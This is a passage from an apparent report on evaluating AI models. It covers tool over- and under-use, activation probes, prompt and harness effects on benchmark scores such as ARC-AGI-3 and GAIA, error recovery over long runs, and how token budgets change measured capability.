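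In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues estimated what each model knew by running every question 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they got right less than 20% of the time, so the same model can both overuse and underuse tools.

Training may explain some of the unnecessary calls. Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers and reward them only for a correct final answer. That scheme doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, and they may occasionally help. In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, the number of rounds of tool calls rose by as much as 65% with such a reward. When they also rewarded efficiency, the number fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy.

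### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about how to count errors. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B missed 153 necessary calls and made 189 unnecessary ones, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues class it as overusing the tool. But it needed the tool on only 256 of the 817 questions. It missed 60% of the necessary calls and made unnecessary ones on 34% of the remaining questions, which looks more like underuse. On a benchmark full of easy questions, error counts will tend to suggest overuse because the model has few chances to miss a necessary call.

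The two studies also set different thresholds for when a question needs a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues required at least one wrong answer in ten attempts, while Zeng and colleagues required more than four in eight. A question that a model gets right 80% of the time would usually need a tool by the first definition but not by the second, so the same tool call could count as necessary in one study and unnecessary in the other.

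Tasks also differ in how clearly they require a tool. When Paturi and colleagues asked for something that clearly required the connected tool, such as the current weather in Paris, six models called it in 85.8% to 100% of cases without being told to. These rates are much higher than for TruthfulQA, whose questions look answerable from memory even when the model's memory is wrong. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator and underused search, so even one model's tendency to overuse or underuse tools can depend on the tool.

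Finally, the prompt and the harness affect the result. Llama-3.2-3B called a calculator on 28% of the arithmetic problems in Cheng, Fan and colleagues' study, but on 97% of the GSM-Hard problems in Wu and colleagues' study. For search, the rates were 20% on TruthfulQA and 100% on the requests from ChatGPT conversations. The questions, prompts and harness all differed, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. But a call rate from one study is a poor guide to how often the same model will call tools elsewhere.

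### Do models register that they need a tool?

A model might fail to call a tool it needs because nothing inside it distinguishes the question from an easy one. Researchers check this by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Sun and colleagues' probe predicted whether the model would fail the task without a tool, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

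The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't, and guessing would give 0.5. The models therefore contained information about whether a task needed a tool, even though they often made the wrong decision.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool call was needed and another to predict whether the model would make one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Just before the model started to write, the two directions were almost at right angles, though they should be similar if the model based its decision on need. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine of the angle between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the two models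 that the researchers traced question by question, most errors were cases where the probe for need was right but the model acted otherwise. The paper calls this the knowing-doing gap.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can find information that the model never uses. Long sums look harder than short ones, so a probe could be relying partly on length. That would fit the probe's weaker results on TruthfulQA, where hard and easy questions look alike. Sun and colleagues' probes still scored at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, which suggests that they detected more than difficulty, although each level mixed 15 kinds of task.

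The evidence is better on what happens when researchers act on these signals. Cheng, Fan and colleagues used the probe for need to force or block calls on new questions, and Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* reports that pushing a model's activations towards tool use raised its accuracy on factual questions from 0.29 to 0.56, with about one search per question. The model could already search and use the results, but by default it often didn't.

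Predicting whether a tool call will help is harder than predicting whether the model needs one. Wu and colleagues' probes usually predicted need better than the models' own statements did, but their probes for usefulness were unreliable. Usefulness also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

### Code or text

Researchers met an earlier version of this problem when OpenAI gave its models Code Interpreter, a tool for running Python. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied when models of that time chose to write code. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and very large numbers correctly with code. It made errors on numbers in between, which were too big to multiply reliably in text but apparently not big enough to prompt it to use code.

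Smaller models sometimes made better choices about when to use code. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code for slightly complex multiplications and got them all right. In Game 24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, never used code. The two smaller models used it in most cases and did notably better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the larger model. A tester who tried GPT-4o only on Game 24 could have wrongly concluded that it couldn't run code.

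Writing code didn't guarantee a good method. Given the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operations until one worked. GPT-4o-mini guessed an expression, used Python only to check it, and guessed again when it was wrong.

These models are now old, and later results show no simple link between size and tool use. Zeng and colleagues found that on easy problems, Qwen3-32B made fewer tool calls per problem than Qwen3-8B (0.37 against 0.56), while Qwen2.5-32B made more than Qwen2.5-7B (1.47 against 1.03).

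### How the wording of the prompt changes tool use

When a model doesn't call a tool on its own, the simplest remedy is to ask it to. When Chen and colleagues added "Use code to answer the following question" to the prompt, the models always wrote code. Their answers to Game 24 were no better than when they had to work in text, and sometimes worse, because much of the code only wrote out guesses like those of GPT-4o-mini. This instruction can therefore show that a model is able to write and run code, but it may hide how well the model uses code when it chooses to.

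Telling models to use fewer tools can also make them skip calls they need. Sun and colleagues compared five wordings. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut about 0.55 calls per easy task, averaged over six models, but also 0.35 calls per hard task, where the models generally could not succeed without a tool. Accuracy on hard tasks fell by 11.1 points. The effect varied, and Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy on hard tasks, perhaps because it had been making so many unnecessary calls. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) makes the general point that stricter prompts change a model's overall tendency to call tools without targeting the decisions that were wrong.

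Chat products often have standing instructions that users can't see. If those instructions discourage tool use to save money, the model may not call a tool even when a question needs one.

Asking a model to think first can also make it worse at using tools. Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This removed some unnecessary calls, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. A tester reading those answers might blame the tool or the connection, although both models called tools readily without that instruction.

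A tester might instead ask, "Do you need a tool for this?" Cheng, Fan and colleagues asked their four small models a similar yes-or-no question before letting them answer. The replies were a poor guide to whether a tool was needed. On 18% to 49% of questions, depending on the model and the subject, asking also changed whether the model called a tool, compared with giving it the task alone. Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need a tool for any TruthfulQA question and then never searched, although it had searched on 27% of the same questions when it wasn't asked first.

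A more specific instruction can sometimes help. In Paturi and colleagues' tests with an unnecessary tool, adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of correct answers from 23.4% to 64.4%. However, the model also used the tool somewhat less often on questions that did need it.

Vague prompts cause a different kind of underuse, in which the model calls some tools but stops before checking everything available. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 office, teaching and technical tasks written in the brief style of real users. In one, the model has to update candidates' records from a set of résumés and handle anyone who applied for a closed position differently. The prompt doesn't give the format for the records or say where open positions are listed, so the model has to look up both in the connected database.

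Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model tested, completed 38.6% of the tasks and took 20.2 steps on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 8.3 steps and completed 3.7%. Both averages were far below the 100 steps the harness allowed. Li and colleagues suggest that models often failed because they ended a task without exploring enough of what was available. Extra reasoning did not make up for this in GPT-5, which completed 29.0% of the tasks at its high reasoning setting and 30.6% at its standard one. These are 2025 models and newer ones are stronger, but a vague prompt still partly tests how far a model will explore without being asked.

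## How much does the software around the model change what a test finds?

Changing the harness can change a model's score as much as changing the prompt, and sometimes far more. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

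### What the harness controls

The harness controls which tools a model knows about and when it may use them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used two harnesses that first prompt the model for a plan. One gives the model no tools while it plans, and the other instructs it not to call any. Someone who read only that first output would see a plan and no tool calls, even though the model could search the web and run code in the next stage.

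Testing software can also block a combination of tools that a model supports. Starace used Inspect, an open-source program from AISI. Inspect blocked Gemini from running with both its built-in web search and other tools, with an error message that Gemini did not yet support this combination. Google had lifted that restriction in March 2026. Starace edited two passages of Inspect's code and repeated a question that had failed with the error, and Gemini answered it correctly.

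The format of tool calls also affects what a test finds. In the simplest design, the harness searches the model's ordinary text for a pattern. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes "Calculate(1 + 2)" and gets back "3". If the model words the request slightly differently, the harness may treat it as part of the answer and run nothing. Native function calling uses a structured format instead. In Gurram's tests, Qwen2.5-14B called tools far more often with native function calling.

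A model can react to a failed call only if the harness passes on a usable error message. In Starace's experiment, a poorly handled error ended 314 runs of Claude models. The harness shortened long conversations by removing old tool calls, some of which contained web addresses. Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that appear in the conversation, so it could no longer open pages the model had found earlier. The tool returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognize, so the library failed to read the response, and the next request to Anthropic's servers also failed. Starace patched the library partway through the experiment so that the model could receive an ordinary tool error instead, but some runs still ended at this point.

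Finally, the harness determines when a run stops. One of Starace's harnesses has the model review its first answer in a separate role, and sends the work back if the review finds a fault. A ReAct harness tested in 2024 by ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, performed very poorly until the researchers added code to cut off commands that ran too long and to shorten long outputs. In Starace's experiment, 39 runs ended because the conversation had become too long for the model to read.

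### What the model remembers between steps

Memory management probably accounts for much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. Sol writes private reasoning before it acts, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started dropping the oldest messages.

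OpenAI ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from step to step. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. These scores compare the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company didn't publish separate scores for each setting, so we can't tell which mattered more.

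OpenAI benefits from a harness that raises its scores, but ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, has since measured the same effect. ARC Prize now tests some models in two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one uses the provider's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

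| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Sol come from the public games and OpenAI's own version of the harness, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from different reasoning settings, because each is the best result in its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for every setting. Going from the low setting to the maximum raised the model's score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the adapted one. Someone who tested the model only in the standard harness at the low setting would have had little reason to suspect that it could master these games.

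### Five models in three harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives models no outside tools, so it can't show how the harness affects web searches or code. Starace's experiment can. It used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the design and predictions in advance and tested five models, each in three harnesses:

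- ReAct, the basic loop of reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plans, acts and reviews its work in three separate roles.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Each model tried 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. GAIA's official scorer marked the answers. Reasoning mode was off throughout, so the scores probably understate what these models could do. The table shows accuracy at Level 2, leaving out the runs that ended on the fetch error.

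| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

The harness even changed which model scored higher. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by about 21 points in ReAct but trailed it by about six in Planner-Actor-Rater.

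The size of the gap for Opus is uncertain, partly because the fetch error affected only the two harnesses with a planning stage. If we count runs that ended in this error as wrong answers, Opus scored 14.0 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in ReAct, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.2 to 22.1. If we leave those runs out, the difference is 27.9 points. This may overstate the difference, because the error tended to occur in long runs, which probably involved harder questions, so the true figure is likely to be between the two. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, whose runs never had this error, the differences were 5.8 and 1.6 points, small enough to be chance.

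The ReAct harness also had different tools from the other two, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Starace writes that the choice of harness alone moved accuracy by as much as 28 points, which is fair if the tools count as part of the harness. But that difference doesn't show that planning or reviewing helped. The two harnesses with identical tools differed by only one point for Opus, three for Sonnet and four for GPT-5.5. They differed by 11 points for Gemini and 26 for Haiku, in opposite directions, so the structure of the loop mattered for some models.

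Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. At Level 1 this held within the Claude family, where the largest gap between harnesses was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all. A capable model may do well on easy questions in almost any harness but need a good one for hard questions.

The harness also affected how often the models called tools. At Level 2, they averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. As in the earlier studies, more tool calls did not mean better results. When a tool call failed partway through, the models still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts in ReAct, 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor.

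Two other 2026 studies, which Starace summarizes, suggest limits to these effects. Ndzomga compared 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks and found that changing the harness made exact scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the systems fairly stable. Reversals like the one between Opus and GPT-5.5 may therefore be uncommon. In *Safety under scaffolding*, Gringras tested six models in four configurations on safety benchmarks, with a sample of 62,808. The harness had only a small effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. A large effect on GAIA therefore doesn't imply an equally large one on every kind of test.

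### Why the harness seemed to matter less in 2024

Two years earlier, training seemed to matter much more than the harness. ARC Evals tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering questions with the help of the web. In the simplest harness, which read actions from the model's text and offered only a command line and Python, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks. The version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the group's best harness produced a gain of about the same size.

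The researchers then improved the harness around the June 2023 model in three stages. They switched to native function calling, then added tools for browsing, editing files and working with images. In the last stage, the model generated eight options for each action, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Across the three stages, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

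A bad harness lowered performance more clearly than a good one raised it. Two publicly available harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the researchers' simplest design with the same model. The comparison between training and harness is somewhat unfair, because the researchers spent only a day or two adapting the prompt for the raw model.

Jacovi's results from the same year support the same conclusion. Google researchers ran more than 340 experiments in which models such as Flan-PaLM and GPT-3 learned to use a tool only from a few worked examples in the prompt. In almost all settings, the models did no better with tools than without them, even on difficult calculations and questions about obscure subjects, where tools should help most. Some methods used up to ten times as much text.

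Part of the explanation is that the researchers compared the tools with strong alternatives, such as letting a model without a calculator imitate one in text. Earlier studies had often put the model without tools at a disadvantage by forcing it to follow a procedure designed for tools. Jacovi concluded that training models to use tools was more promising than showing them examples, and developers have since widely adopted such training. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well current models use tools, though its advice on fair comparisons still applies. One recommendation was to give every method the same tools, which Starace's ReAct harness did not do.

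Other results from the period show that a new harness could raise scores much more on a particular kind of task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% in a new harness. Starace cites a less extreme case from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of programming tasks rose from 33% to 62.2% with more elicitation. These gains are compatible with the eight points that ARC Evals found, because that figure is an average over 12 very different groups of tasks, and a harness designed for one kind of task can suit it much better than a general one.

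### Does the gain belong to the model?

Anwar and colleagues objected in 2024 that a specialized harness may do part of the work itself, or that its instructions may teach the model the skill during the test. A higher score would then reflect what the harness's designers knew, and the original low score might have been a fair measure of the model.

ARC Prize decided to test every model in the same plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the human intelligence that went into a task-specific system, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The article reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that suited the harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the 97.1% evidently came from a strategy that worked only for the first game.

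The objection is weaker against the adapted harness in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in applying the objection to that score. Retaining a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the rules of a game. A better memory isn't enough to win either, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help, although on a different set of games.

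One way to check whether a harness is responsible for a model's score is to run a weaker model in it. If it were, the weaker model should score almost as well. In Starace's planner-then-executor harness, Gemini answered 86% of the Level 2 questions correctly and Haiku 24%, so most of Gemini's success must have depended on the model. The check isn't perfect, because a harness might include a few instructions from which only a strong model can learn a skill.

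Sometimes the model builds the extra software itself. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no way to run code. That is a good reason not to compare them directly with human scores. But the model deserves credit for the programs, because it wrote them itself rather than getting them from a human designer.

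People use a model together with the software around it, so OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its products use. This is good advice for someone choosing a product, who has no reason to care how the model would do without its normal memory. It is less helpful for comparing models, since one provider may have built better software around its model than another.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, including how well each one selects what to write down, while the adapted harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. Both scores are correct even when the first is low and the second is high, so neither alone should be treated as a measure of the model's ability.

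Credit for an answer reached with a tool also depends on which ability is being tested, because the tool is meant to do part of the work. A model that calls a calculator and reports the right product has shown that it can use a calculator, but not that it can multiply.

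## What appears only after many steps?

Some abilities can't show in a model's first output because they depend on the results of earlier actions. A model has to run a command before it can read the error message, and finish some work before it can check that work. The chemistry run described earlier, for example, began with a failed installation.

### Errors and recovery

Long runs also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has *N* necessary steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets them all right is *p<sup>N</sup>*. With *p* = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). At 300 steps it is about 5%.

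This calculation leaves out recovery, which the same paper adds in a simple model. At each step after an error, the agent repairs the damage with probability *r*, or the error ruins the run with probability *b*. The chance that the agent repairs the damage before the run is lost is *r* / (*r* + *b*). If *b* is 0.05, this chance is 50% when *r* is 0.05 and 80% when *r* is 0.20. Success in long runs therefore depends heavily on how quickly a model notices and repairs its mistakes.

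*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may have errors that are easier to fix, so recovery may not explain the whole difference.

Fixing one error is weak evidence that a model will finish the task. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tracked financial modelling tasks in which an agent made at least one error. MiniMax M2.5 fixed an error in 47% of these tasks but finished only 9% correctly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 50% and 45%. Recovery can also take many steps. In *SecondChance* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 model calls per complete recovery, including calls from failed attempts, while Llama-3.3-70B needed 415.

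Models recover more easily when something alerts them to the problem. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they often missed later stages of a job when no error message prompted them. Even when agents notice an error, they often fail to recover. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use agents resumed their own failed runs without a warning. They completed 15.6% of the runs in which they recognized the error and 12.2% of those in which they didn't.

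### An early measurement

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used MINT, a benchmark of 586 reasoning, coding and decision-making tasks, to measure how much extra steps help. They gave 20 models a Python interpreter or a simulated household, and set a limit of between one and five steps, which they call "turns". With a limit of one, a model had to answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved.

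| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| Lemur-70B (chat) | 3.8 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B (base) | 0.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Each added step raised the models' scores by about 1 to 8 percentage points on average. These averages come from fitting a straight line to each model's scores, and the actual gains were uneven. Claude Instant 1 gained 20 points from its second step but only 1.5 from its fifth, and CodeLLaMA-7B's score fell at the end.

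The models' ranking also changed. Claude 2 solved more than twice as many tasks as Claude Instant 1 when both had to answer immediately, but fell behind from the third step on. A tester who compared only their immediate answers would have picked the model that did worse when given tools and more steps.

Two design choices make the gains look larger than they would be on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues removed tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo could finish within two steps, which partly explains its low scores at the start. They also allowed two proposed answers per task and told the model if the first was wrong, so some of the gain came from a second chance rather than the tools.

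### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

Current models can use far more than five steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, June 2026) is the broadest study so far of what happens when models are given more steps. It covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark included all 12.

The main experiment tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

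- TerminalBench, 86 tasks on a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software engineering problems.
- FrontierMath, 12 very difficult mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions, with multiple-choice questions left out so that a model could not simply try every option.
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations.

The models had a command line and Python on the first three and no tools on the other two. The researchers added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests. In one, ten models had attempted 71 short tasks, and in the other, five had attempted The Last Ones, a long exercise scored in 32 steps.

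All the models in the main experiment worked in the same ReAct harness, which differed from common practice in three ways. It had a larger budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, compacted conversations once they passed 130,000 tokens, and allowed repeated submissions. After each answer, the harness prompted the model to refine it or try something quite different, up to 999 times. The attempt ended early if a second model judged that three or more consecutive answers were equivalent.

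Each model attempted every task five times without feedback, where the harness displayed only "Your answer has been saved". It made another five attempts with feedback, where the harness showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Limit in the study | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Curve at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
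| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Flat for the two oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Mostly flat, but only well past the usual budget |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Flat for all six, within the usual budget |
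| Short cyber tasks | not stated | 50 million | not stated | Rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | not stated | 100 million | not stated | Rising for three of five models |

The paper's table of gains uses percent signs, but the figures are percentage points (or points on HealthBench's scale). The limits were between 10 and about 600 times the usual budgets, taking the lowest budget where published tests vary. But McFadyen and colleagues calculated the gains from the highest budget, which understates how much larger budgets help on the two software benchmarks. TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with only 37% more tokens. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

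The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. Gains also varied greatly between models.

### Why a rising curve makes the score a lower bound

For each model, McFadyen and colleagues plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded within a given number of tokens. On a pass-or-fail task, an attempt counts as 0 until its first correct answer and as 1 from then on. If κ<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of tokens attempt *i* had used when it first succeeded, the height of the curve at *t* tokens is the share of attempts with κ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *t*.

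An attempt that has succeeded stays successful, so the curve can never fall. With more tokens, the same attempts would therefore have scored at least as high as they did at the cut-off. If the curve is still rising there, some attempts were probably about to succeed, so the reported score probably understates what the model could do in that harness.

The study counted a curve as "still rising" if its slope over the last doubling of the token budget was at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a fairly generous test, since the last doubling needs to add only 0.3 points. Some researchers instead report the score at which a curve levels off, but METR (2026) notes that this score isn't well defined if the curve never levels off.

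A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can have different causes. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it seemed to have reached the limit of its ability and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. The harness can also flatten a curve. Without feedback, 65.5% of attempts on TerminalBench and 92% to 100% on the other benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer. These attempts had tokens left, so a larger budget alone would not have helped, but a harness that got the model to try something new might have.

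Readers often can't tell where a published score sits on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues looked up 61 published descriptions of tests on these benchmarks and found that 42 lacked a token limit and 57 lacked a step limit.

### A second answer, with and without feedback

In a single-prompt test, the tester usually judges the first answer. Letting the models submit again raised their scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain was 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

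These gains were measured by counting an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. A user without an answer key wouldn't know which answer to pick. When the researchers counted only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

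Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, and it was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, however, models reached 90% of their total gain within five submissions with feedback and needed 14 without it.

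Ordinary users can rarely judge every answer correctly. Programmers with automatic tests come close, so the results with feedback are more realistic for code than for medical advice.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with ten million tokens can use them in one long attempt (serial) or in ten attempts of one million each (parallel). If each short attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. But if the task needs two million tokens and each attempt stops at one million, *p* is zero, so running more attempts doesn't help.

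McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in at least one of ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
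| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

For HealthBench, "solved" means scoring above 0.38, the median of the best scores. On the two benchmarks without tools, fresh attempts helped a lot and became worthwhile early. On the three with tools, they helped only once each attempt was long enough to make progress. The gain from ten attempts tended to shrink with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt.

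*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group, gives stronger evidence that a model can learn within a run. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either continuously or in six two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six short attempts averaged 36.1. Taking the best of six attempts gives more chances of a lucky score, so the continuous runs' lead must come from what the agent had built and learned earlier in the run.

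One EdgeBench run shows how uneven this progress can be. An agent using GPT-5.5 tried to recreate the published analysis of a gravitational wave signal. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after feedback on each part of the score had shown the agent which was weakest.

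Very long runs can lose this advantage. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems with no known best solution. They compared the agents' progress with what repeated fresh attempts would achieve. If one person makes *n* attempts and another makes *m*, all equally good on average, the odds that the first has the best result are *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, tenfold odds are worth 400 points, so fresh attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

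Several agents improved faster than that at first, but all of them improved more slowly at the largest budgets. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and has increasing trouble abandoning it, so additional steps only refine the details. Human contestants on similar problems kept improving for days, and the ten best overtook two agents that had levelled off.

The best plan can therefore lie between one long session and many short ones. On a packing puzzle with a total of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one by 264 Elo points and ten by 355, which means that three sessions would find the better packing about 82% and 89% of the time, respectively. This also helps reconcile the study with EdgeBench, whose two-hour attempts may have been too short. The best session length varies by task, and Liu and colleagues couldn't predict it without first measuring the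 curve.

### Why a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* combined these results with data on how long tasks take people. About 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March, reports that these solutions appeared between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

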